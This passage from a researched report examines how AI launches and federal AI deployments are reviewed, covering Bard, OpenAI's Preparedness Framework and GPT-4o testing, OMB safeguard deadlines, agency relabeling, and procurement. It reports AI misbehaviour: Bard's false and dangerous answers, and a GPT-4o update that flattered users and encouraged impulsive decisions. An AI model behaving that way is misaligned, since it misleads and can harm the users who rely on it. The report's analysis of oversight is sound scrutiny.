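Both sides therefore agree that the head of the review group edited her reviewers' work before the launch, but they disagree about whether the edits made Bard look safer. Gennai's second point matters more for the sequencing rule, because calling a product an experiment took the decision away from the reviewers, which is reclassification by deployment status. The label had some basis, since Google began with a waitlist and displayed warnings about wrong answers. But it was a large experiment, open to the public in two countries, and the reviewers knew about the safeguards when they recommended against release.

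Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (April 2023) gave a second account, based on current and former employees and internal documents. Staff who had tried Bard before launch called it "a pathological liar", and one reported that its scuba diving advice could have led to serious injury or death. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She had passed the evaluation to a group of senior leaders from research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch.

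If so, the senior leaders had the power to stop Bard, which the reviewers lacked, and chose to proceed. Nobody outside Google can establish whether those leaders read the original recommendation or only the edited document. In Australia, Cabinet approved Robodebt without seeing the legal advice against it. A leader who overrules a reviewer has at least had to consider the objection, but if someone lower down edits the review first, the leader may not have to.

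### One week for GPT-4o

In December 2023 OpenAI published a more exact rule in its Preparedness Framework, a plan for testing its most advanced models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A team rated each model "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" for each type of risk, and OpenAI would release only models rated "medium" or "low", according to The Edge Singapore. According to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), an advisory group would review the results and pass them to the executives and directors, and the directors could reverse the executives' decisions.

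The advisory group could therefore make recommendations but could not forbid a release. OpenAI's own rule would block a release with a bad enough rating, so testers needed enough time to rate it accurately.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the framework's first major test. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, according to a Washington Post investigation republished in full by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

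A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had practiced in the weeks before and had booked human evaluators in several cities, so that everyone could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also warned the advisory group to expect little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

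The two sides largely agree on what happened but disagree on whether a week was enough. The Post's sources do not name any test that OpenAI left out, and many employees expected the model to pass anyway. Some of the public criticism around the story is also less specific than it seems. William Saunders, a research engineer, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February, three months before the launch. Jan Leike, who left days after the launch, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" but did not mention that week of tests.

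The most sensible part of the arrangement was a fallback plan that the preparedness team had agreed on with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A reviewer with a worrying result could then ask OpenAI to launch a different model on the same day rather than cancel the launch, which made it much easier to object. Someone still had to spot the problem within the week, however, and the advisers who might have done so were also short of time.

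The tests finished before the launch, so GPT-4o does not show whether OpenAI would have kept to its rule with a review still incomplete. The delay of its voice feature is closer to a test of that. OpenAI said it had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue safety work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that voice had been delayed until the fall because of ongoing safety tests. If safety was the real reason, which only OpenAI's word supports, the company kept to its rule for that feature by holding it back while a review was unfinished.

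The preparedness team member said that afterwards the team had agreed, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

### From months to days

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, compared with several months previously. She had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing. One tester said OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Some of those testing a new model, o3, had less than a week.

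 Competition set the pace, in the testers' view, because OpenAI wanted to release new models quickly to keep up with its rivals.

OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson said that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that describing the testing as reduced was not very fair.

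Both accounts can be true, because automation speeds up some kinds of testing much more than others. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight and grade the answers, which once took people weeks. It helps less with finding dangers that nobody has written a question about. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. If that is typical, a test lasting a few days will mostly find dangers that the testers already knew to look for.

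Some thorough tests are also inherently slow. Testers can train a model further on a risky subject, such as bioengineering, to measure how much it could help a skilled attacker. OpenAI had promised to do this, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, noticed that the promise was missing from the new version of the Preparedness Framework, published that same April. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was otherwise happy to see the update. His criticism is easier to check than the testers' anonymous accounts because anyone can compare the two versions.

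That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it had committed to publish such reports for its most advanced, or "frontier", models, but it said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". Whether the commitment applied depended on that label, which OpenAI chose itself. In its announcement, the company had promoted GPT-4.1 as a significant improvement on GPT-4o, its main model, in coding and in following instructions. Without a report, outsiders cannot find out how long the tests lasted, though its absence does not prove that OpenAI skipped them.

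A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised". By then OpenAI had consolidated its safety governance under the advisory group, whose members it did not name. The report that reviews fell from months to days relies on eight unnamed people and the company's partial agreement. It is evidence that reviews got shorter, but it does not identify a launch that went ahead against a reviewer's objection.

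### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI itself documented such a launch a few weeks later. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. The model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

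Training was part of the cause. Developers train a chatbot to raise a score meant to measure how good its answers are, and for this update OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that score. People tend to reward agreement, and adding their ratings weakened the part of the score that had kept flattery in check.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests and in a trial that compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before a launch, said that the new version's behavior "felt" slightly off. None had specifically flagged flattery, and OpenAI had no test that measured it.

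OpenAI launched the model despite its testers' unease because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured whether users were pleased. The thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem measured the same thing, so a flattering model was likely to do well on both.

This account comes only from OpenAI, but its central facts are credible because the company was admitting something against its own interest. The company mentions no fixed launch date. The pressure to release the update came from good results, and the testers had no comparable evidence against it. They had no power to stop the update, and the decision-makers who did have that power went ahead despite knowing of the doubts.

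OpenAI's rules partly explain the choice. The company already treated some safety risks as reasons to block a launch, but it had used its tests for misbehavior such as deception mainly to track progress. Evidence that the model helped with weapons could therefore trigger a rule, but a tester's dislike of its personality was only an opinion.

OpenAI changed this after the withdrawal. It undertook to:

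- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible grounds for blocking a launch
- block launches on the strength of testers' judgment, even when user trials look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try updates early and comment on them

The second change addresses the April mistake most directly, because it lets testers' doubts count against a launch before anyone has found a way to measure them. It does not give the testers a veto, since the people who decide on launches still judge whether a doubt is serious enough to stop one, and they will usually have data showing that users like the new model.

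## The US federal rule to meet safeguards by a date or stop, 2024 to 2026

The White House budget office (OMB) writes the AI rules for US civilian agencies, whereas OpenAI wrote its own launch rules and could change them after a bad release. OMB has twice set a deadline for agencies' riskiest AI to meet a list of safeguards or go out of use, first 1 December 2024 and then 3 April 2026. The deadlines covered hundreds of systems. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, so outsiders can follow much of what happened. The Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventory and the safeguards.

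### The first deadline, December 2024

OMB issued the first version, memo M-24-10, in March 2024 under President Biden. It covered much the same systems as the later high-impact label, but under two labels, one for AI that affected people's rights and one for AI that affected their safety. An agency with such a system had until 1 December 2024 to do the following, or stop using it:

- assess the system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation
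- monitor it in use, train its operators, keep a human able to step in and tell the public about it
- if it affected rights, also check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups, consult the people affected and offer them a human to appeal to

An agency that could not meet the safeguards in time could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular system. It had to explain why it could not comply, how it would limit the risk in the meantime and how it would eventually meet the requirements. The agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement.

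In the government's combined inventory that December, 206 of the 227 uses flagged as affecting rights or safety, about 91%, had extensions. At most 21 had met the requirements on time, and fewer if some of those were not yet running.

The 91% describes only the first count of flagged uses, and the number later grew. The 227 uses in that count were about 13% of the more than 1,700 uses that the Federation of American Scientists reported for the end of 2024. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, puts the flagged share for that year at roughly 16% in *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

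By this count, the first deadline mostly failed to stop agencies from running unreviewed systems. The agencies had only eight months, though, and some of the work, such as consulting the people affected, is slow. An extension at least required a written plan and the agreement of someone outside the agency.

OMB, now under President Trump, rescinded the memo on 3 April 2025, before the extended date, and gave agencies another 365 days. A system that had missed the original deadline could now run for 16 months beyond it.

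### What the 2025 memo kept and changed

The replacement, M-25-21, merged the two labels into one, "high-impact", and kept "principal basis" as the test. OMB now requires seven practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to comment. Most carried over from the Biden memo, so Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that agencies had really had two years to prepare.

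The new memo no longer explicitly requires agencies to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Agencies must still describe any data about legally protected groups and plan against unlawful discrimination.

If a system falls short, the memo says the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Unlike its predecessor, the memo has no extension clause, but it is less strict than that suggests, because an agency that was going to miss the date could still keep a system running through a waiver, a pilot exemption or reclassification. None of these needs OMB's approval in advance, whereas an extension did.

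The memo is less clear about systems launched during the one-year grace period. One clause requires agencies to complete an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", but another gives them 365 days to document all seven practices, including the impact assessment. A cautious agency would read the year as time to catch up on old systems, while an agency in a hurry could read it as permission to launch new ones before assessing them.

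### Sorting systems before the deadline

The safeguards apply only to systems labeled high-impact, so agencies decided much of the outcome months earlier, when they assigned those labels in their 2025 inventories.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its list on 28 January 2026. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS labeled 51 active uses high-impact and 108 not high-impact. Another 46 fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as law enforcement and biometrics, but DHS decided they did not meet the definition. For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the tool only supported a decision and was not the principal basis for it.

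One of them is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that uses generative AI to pull information from records such as warrants. DHS says the tool produces only addresses in a standard format, and that officers check them before acting. Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, describes an app that immigration agents use to map "potential deportation targets" in an area. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude calls the reliance on human review a fallacy.

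OMB's memo gives some support to each side. It says AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an officer's check does not by itself exempt a tool. But a footnote says AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. Whether ELITE is high-impact depends on how often officers go to a door mainly because the tool produced the address, which DHS's short justification does not discuss.

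The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used the high-impact label even less. It listed nearly 450 uses and marked two as high-impact, neither of them yet deployed. By comparison, DHS marked 23% of its uses as high-impact, the Justice Department 36% and Veterans Affairs 59%. None of the four uses that HHS flagged in 2024 kept a label requiring safeguards. One of the four is a tool that organizes data about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS labeled it "safety-impacting" in 2024 but now says it only extracts key facts from notices.

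The definition had barely changed between the two lists, so either officials interpreted it differently or the tools changed. In one case, the tool may have changed. In 2024, HHS planned to use AI to recommend to staff which reports about the safety of released children to read first. A very similar entry in the 2025 list mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If HHS dropped the ranking, a lower label is fair. Anex-Ries complained that the public gets a justification "only two sentences long", which is too short to show whether HHS did so.

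### What agencies reported in April 2026

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The main results, from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, were these:

| Agency | High-impact uses after the deadline | Uses that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | One, which strips out personal information; Labor says it complies | Paused or ended, according to a spokesperson, who named none |
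| NASA | One, with monitoring plans and an independent review unfinished | NASA says it removed them |
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed, with all nine compliance fields filled in | Four went back to pre-deployment or retired |
| State | Two, neither with information on appeals | Both stayed on the list; a third, earlier a pilot, retired |
| Energy | None deployed | Relabeled its two deployed uses as not high-impact |
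| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One deployed, not yet compliant | Still "coordinating"; relabeled a different use |
| Justice, DHS, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory | No reply |

Veterans Affairs has the best record here. It reported on every safeguard for each of its 90 uses, which include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. FedScoop's count combines retirements with changes of status, so it is unclear how many of the other four uses stopped. If the department took any of them out of clinics because they were not ready, it followed the rule in those cases.

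The Labor Department's statement is the closest to what OMB ordered, but readers cannot check it because the department's earlier inventory had no risk labels to show which risky systems disappeared. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that two of those guardrails were unfinished. The EPA promised "any necessary corrective actions" and carried on, in effect giving itself the extension that OMB had removed from the rule.

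The two systems the Department of Energy relabeled were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Copilot is a general office assistant, comparable to the staff chat tools at Veterans Affairs and the Food and Drug Administration, and it is quite plausible that nobody's rights depend on its output. The timing is still awkward, because the department made the correction in the same update in which it would otherwise have had to show safeguards.

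Energy also had one of the few waivers that FedScoop found in use. Its chief AI officer had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Energy classed that tool as not high-impact, so it presumably needed no waiver. Officials could avoid signing a waiver by reclassifying a tool as not high-impact.

The Justice Department, whose inventory also covers the FBI, left the largest gap in the public record apart from DHS. More than a third of its listed uses were high-impact, yet it posted no update in April. It may have finished the work without publishing it, but the public cannot tell whether the FBI's uses met the safeguards, stopped or continued without them.

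### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. An agent photographs someone's face or identity document, or captures fingerprints, and the app sends the images to matching systems run by CBP. According to EconoTimes, ICE wrote in its inventory entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models.

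ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, 47 days after OMB issued its memo. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes facial matching for law enforcement, and DHS labeled the app high-impact. The public learned of the app from the news site 404 Media. DHS did not list it until January 2026, eight months after launch.

By then agents were using it in immigration operations, but ICE's own entry showed how little of the review was complete. FedScoop found that ICE:

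- was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential impacts
- had not finished the monitoring that would alert it to security problems or violations of privacy and civil liberties
- had no fail-safe to limit serious harm, and no appeal process for people who wanted to contest a result

ICE had 65 days left to fix this or switch the app off. The deadline passed, DHS published nothing, and FedScoop still described the app as in use. DHS had been on limited operations for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, since "people knew this deadline was coming up". A shutdown can delay an assessment, but OMB's remedy for a late one was to stop using the app, which takes far less staff time than finishing the assessment.

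A DHS update dated 12 June and published in July still listed the app as deployed and high-impact. The monitoring entry now read "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". DHS gave no monitoring results and no error rate.

The published entries do not show whether ICE completed every requirement between late January and the 3 April deadline. If it did not, it kept using the app when OMB's memo required it to stop. If it did, this case does not show whether the deadline would have made ICE stop. The entries do show that ICE used a face-recognition tool on the public for eight months without a finished impact assessment. ICE therefore did not meet OMB's requirement to assess before deploying, unless the one-year grace period also covered new systems.

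ICE's lack of control over the models is a weak defense, because OMB's memo instructs agencies without access to a model's code or data to test the system from outside, for example by submitting queries and observing the outputs.

### Retired, relabeled or left blank

DHS's July update covered far more than one app. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found that DHS had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses, of which it had more than 50. It had also retired four uses, three of them high-impact:

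- ICE's "Hurricane Score", in use since February 2019, rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending.
- An ICE tool had used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés since January 2026. That month's inventory showed its "pre-deployment" testing still in progress after it had gone into use.
- A Coast Guard system detected people in distress in the water.

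These retirements did remove two tools that judged individuals, but it is harder to attribute them to the deadline because FedScoop reports no explanation from DHS. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. Stopping a system can also cause harm, as it might in the Coast Guard case if the crews have nothing as good to replace it.

Other entries changed without any sign that the work had changed. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason, although OMB normally requires a public one, and erased the safeguard information it had previously filled in. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called this possibly the most troubling entry because CBP had done the work and "then deleted the evidence of it".

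DHS did publish a reason for downgrading a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, saying it was only an advanced search function. That reason is debatable, but publishing it lets critics challenge it.

ICE moved its license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" status and deleted the entries in its safeguard fields, which had all read "in progress". Even in an exempt pilot, agencies should apply the safeguards where practicable. ICE gave no explanation, and the blank fields don't show whether the rule led it to cut the program back to a small trial or whether the same agents kept scanning the same roads and only the paperwork changed.

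Other changes to the public list disclosed more about high-impact tools. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, although it listed an appeal process as "not applicable". ICE's real-time translation service, which Bowman said agents used in immigration interviews, moved from "pre-deployment" to "deployed", with a start date of June 2025. The new entry described the supplier and the risks thoroughly. It also showed that this high-impact tool had been in use for about a year while the public list either omitted it or listed it as not yet running.

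### What an inventory can prove

In February 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. In October Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026), on the legal site Just Security, that DHS and ICE had fallen short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes summarizes their complaint as too little detail to judge the risks and effects of particular systems.

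The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because GAO checked whether the required information was present, not whether the systems were accurate or safe. An entry that reads "in progress" under "impact assessment" is complete even though the assessment is unfinished. GAO also did its check before the April deadline and before CBP and ICE deleted fields, so its finding doesn't cover those changes.

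An earlier audit by DHS's inspector general also found 66 AI uses that the department had kept off its public list without formal justification. In 2024, GAO had found that DHS did not verify the list's entries and that one of the two cybersecurity uses on it was not AI.

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported on a review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, published on 28 September. The inspectors asked for the documents behind the entries for five AI uses, and only one of the five had documents describing how the IRS had tested it. Managers said that they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. Undocumented testing is better than none, but a reviewer cannot rely on it to judge whether a model is fit for use. Five cases are too few to generalize from.

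Cohn (2026) also reported, in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems "as of November 2026", seven months after OMB's deadline to complete them or stop using the systems. The IRS evidently missed that deadline and kept at least some of the systems in use.

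Under the IRS policy on AI governance, officials can certify a high-impact pilot to run without some of the safeguards. They can also overrule a colleague who decides that a presumed high-impact system is not high-impact.

### The case for the deadline

Officials can fairly say the deadline prompted work that would otherwise have waited. Veterans Affairs completed its entries for 90 systems, and DHS replaced many "in progress" entries with descriptions of safeguards. Labor says it paused or ended anything that fell short. Among the critics, Bowman said that DHS "deserves credit for revisiting its AI inventory", and Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from its attempt.

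The named cases give only modest support. Between April and July, DHS and the State Department retired four identifiable high-impact uses, and Veterans Affairs may have retired up to four more. In the same period, Energy, the EPA and DHS relabeled at least five high-impact uses as lower impact, and ICE returned another to pilot status. The use State retired had been a pilot, so the safeguards might not have covered it anyway.

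Counting only retired systems understates the rule's effect, though, because a system that meets the safeguards in time can keep running. Most of the benefit, if there was any, came from assessments that led staff to fix a fault, train operators or add a way to appeal. The inventories do not record these changes in a way that allows them to be counted. They show that agencies filled in the forms, but the IRS review suggests that a completed form may have little documentation behind it.

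A deadline also gives outsiders something to ask about. FedScoop could call 28 agencies in April because OMB had set one, and several posted updates within weeks. Press attention may have done as much as OMB to get the entries completed.

### Looser readings after the deadline

By late summer the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, was urging agencies to use the high-impact label less. OPM had concluded that agencies were being "overly cautious" about the label, as an official explained in its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Filling a federal job takes 87 days on average, and the target is 80.

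On 27 August 2026 OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent agencies a memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advising them to adopt AI throughout hiring. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for screening or hiring people. OPM considers four kinds of use "generally not high-impact" all the same:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions
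- supporting decisions about applicants, such as by screening résumés or summarizing candidates
- checking case files for missing documents before a job offer
- analyzing completed hiring as a whole

The argument is that if an official independently reviews the evidence and decides from it, the decision is based on that review, not on the AI output. OPM applies the same reasoning even to AI that scores and ranks candidates, if an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's own answers.

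Human approval alone does not remove the high-impact label. An agency should treat a use as high-impact if officials "ratify AI outputs" without looking at the underlying record, or if AI is the only scorer and nobody can review how it reached a score. An agency that applied these conditions and documented its reasons would explain itself better than DHS did in January.

Meeting the conditions uses up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. Suppose an official would need 100 hours to read 600 applications at ten minutes each. If AI summaries reduce the job to an afternoon, the official has not read the files, and by OPM's own test the summaries are probably a principal basis for the decisions. An agency will struggle to save most of that time and still honestly avoid the high-impact label. OPM supplies model wording for the finding that a use is not high-impact, and a busy personnel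 office may find it easier to adopt that wording than to read the files.

Kupor notes that these are OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and that OMB's memo prevails if the two conflict. Even so, an agency that wants to bring back a tool like ICE's résumé scorer, which ICE itself had labeled high-impact, now has an official argument for doing so without the safeguards.

A revised DHS policy that took effect in September 2026 expanded the department's exceptions. It lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, as Wilkinson reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman objected that waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and have no expiration date.

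The policy does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide rules, so a waiver of OMB's seven safeguards should still have to meet OMB's conditions for waivers. DHS's bans lack that protection where they go further than OMB's memo. Levinson-Waldman, who directs a national security program at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Wilkinson that any capable chief AI officer could put together a justification.

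The same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud before it happens. After ICE had signed the contract, a spokesperson said that if the contractor used AI for this, ICE's information office "will assess" whether the use complied with the department's policy.

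## Generative AI bought and rolled out in US civilian agencies, 2025 to 2026

ICE signed its $125 million monitoring contract before it had reviewed any AI the contractor might use. Buying first makes a review harder, because an official who finds a fault has to argue against something the agency has already paid for.

Under federal purchasing rules from 2025, agencies should do some of their risk review before they sign a contract. That year, the government also began offering agencies commercial chatbots for a dollar or less and sped up the security checks on them. The best-documented rollouts were at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans.

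### What agencies must check before they buy

On 3 April 2025, the day it issued its memo on high-impact AI, OMB issued another on buying AI, known as M-25-22. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to do the following before choosing a product:

- bring together specialists in fields such as security, privacy and law to list the likely risks
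- judge, as far as practicable, whether the product is likely to have high-impact uses
- test what vendors are offering, again as far as practicable, and look for risks that the first list missed

The word "practicable" gives a hurried agency a lot of discretion, but the rules on what the contract must contain are firmer. The contract must let the agency test the system regularly on its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. It must also require the vendor to give the agency enough access and time to finish the tests. A hospital could then try a note-writing tool on its own records instead of relying on the vendor's results.

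An agency has less power to refuse an update. OMB encourages but does not require contracts under which a new version must meet performance standards before release, or the vendor must go back to the old one. It asks agencies only to consider requiring vendors to notify them of new features.

The memo restates the requirement that an AI system have an authorization to operate before deployment, but lists it under contract management, after the purchase. An agency can therefore buy a tool that its own security official later rejects. The official can still refuse authorization, but now has to disappoint everyone who was expecting the tool.

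These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to later renewals. They exclude national security systems and ordinary commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. They also exclude AI that a contractor chooses to use. That exclusion might cover ICE's monitoring contract if ICE left the choice of tools to the contractor.

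### Chatbots for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying office, added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its main purchasing schedule in August 2025 (GSA, 2025). It then negotiated government-wide prices under the OneGov program. It announced the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok offers between 6 August and 25 September, just before the new purchasing rules began to apply.

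| Chatbot | Offer in 2025 | Offer in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The current prices come from GSA's *Buy SI* page. Its title reflects a September 2026 executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". To be sold this way, a service must have passed the government's shared security review or be "in the process" of doing so. GSA does not check whether a chatbot suits a particular agency's work, but it advises agencies to start with a small group of users and measure the results.

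Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said the cheap offers began because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. That is sensible, since a trial can reveal faults that a vendor's demonstration hides. But according to GSA, the AI agreements extended access to about 3.5 million federal employees, which is too many for a trial. An agency that wanted a small trial had to limit access itself, and it had no financial reason to do so because the price was a dollar for the whole agency.

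ProPublica warned that cheap offers can lock customers in. It cited a "free" security upgrade from Microsoft that agencies then kept paying for because switching to a competitor was cumbersome and costly. Chatbots are probably easier to replace, at least until an agency builds its procedures around one, and several vendors are competing for the work. Metered pricing may help reviewers, because a monthly bill gives managers a reason to ask what staff are using the tool for.

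GSA has also been drafting a standard contract clause for AI. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the first version gave the government a license to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose", overriding the vendor's own safety policies. GSA postponed that version in March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June redraft retreated from the license, but it also let vendors keep trade secrets out of the documents they hand over and required agencies to give vendors written notice and time to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Both changes are fair to vendors, but they leave an agency's reviewers with less to read and slow the removal of a vendor that has broken the contract. The clause was still a proposal in August, when an association of contractors sent GSA its comments.

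### The faster security check

A commercial chatbot usually runs on a company's computers, so agency data leaves the agency's network. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a small unit inside GSA, has conducted a single security review of each such cloud service on behalf of all agencies.

In August 2025 FedRAMP moved chatbots to the front of the queue for security review. To qualify, a service had to keep each customer's data separate, show either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to pass a new, faster review within two months (FedRAMP, 2025). It also had to be on GSA's purchasing schedule already, so it was on sale to agencies before the faster review could start.

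The new review, called 20x, relies more on automated evidence and less on paperwork. It also drops the rule that an agency must sponsor a service before FedRAMP reviews it, as GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) noted. This saves time, but a sponsoring agency was also a customer that had examined the product itself.

ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the priority list, was due to pass at the lowest security level by early November 2025. On 31 December, GSA still expected the first three AI services to pass in January. According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT reached the middle level, "Moderate", on 27 April 2026. By then GSA had been offering it for a dollar for more than eight months. The offer did not exempt agencies from the authorization to operate, so an agency that wanted ChatGPT sooner needed its own official to accept the risk.

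That official must still make a decision after FedRAMP approves a service. By law agencies should lean toward accepting a FedRAMP approval, but they can ask for more security if the file does not satisfy them, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). FedRAMP's final review is now meant to give agencies enough information to decide, rather than to eliminate all risk. This division of labor is reasonable because a central office can't know what each agency will type into a chatbot. But FedRAMP reviews security, so a service that invents answers can still pass, and each agency has to check for that itself.

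ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees left to do this work and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while approving record numbers of services. Outside firms paid by the vendors do much of the detailed checking. Former employees called the program little more than a rubber stamp. GSA disputes this and says that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight.

In 2020 the Justice Department approved and deployed Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, a set of email and office services for sensitive data. Other agencies could adopt it while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. FedRAMP spent years asking how Microsoft encrypted data in transit and never got diagrams it considered adequate. In late 2024 its reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product, with a warning to buyers, largely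 because agencies across Washington were already using it.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams. Even if Microsoft is right, the reviewers gave in because so many agencies depended on the product, and that number had grown while the reviewers waited. GSA's "in the process" wording likewise lets chatbot vendors start selling to agencies before their review is finished.

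### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA wanted AI to help its scientists read enormous files on new drugs. After the agency tested a chatbot with some of its scientific reviewers, the commissioner, Marty Makary, set what he called "an aggressive timeline to scale AI agency-wide by June 30". The FDA launched the tool, Elsa, on 2 June 2025, four weeks early. It said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and pick out high-priority inspection targets.

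The FDA called the pilot "very successful" but gave no error rate or other results in its announcement. Makary's evidence was an anecdote from one reviewer, who told him that a task of two to three days now took six minutes, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. The anecdote doesn't show whether the six-minute version was correct.

#### Was there a written assessment?

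No written assessment of Elsa's risks from before the launch has come to light, and the launch announcement mentions none. The closest thing is a statement by Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, which RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reported three weeks after launch. Walsh said the data and software behind Elsa met the "high-impact" requirements of the federal information security law. In that law, "high-impact" refers to the damage a security breach could do and is unrelated to OMB's label for AI. If Walsh was right, the FDA had done security work on Elsa, but such work does not measure how often a summary is wrong.

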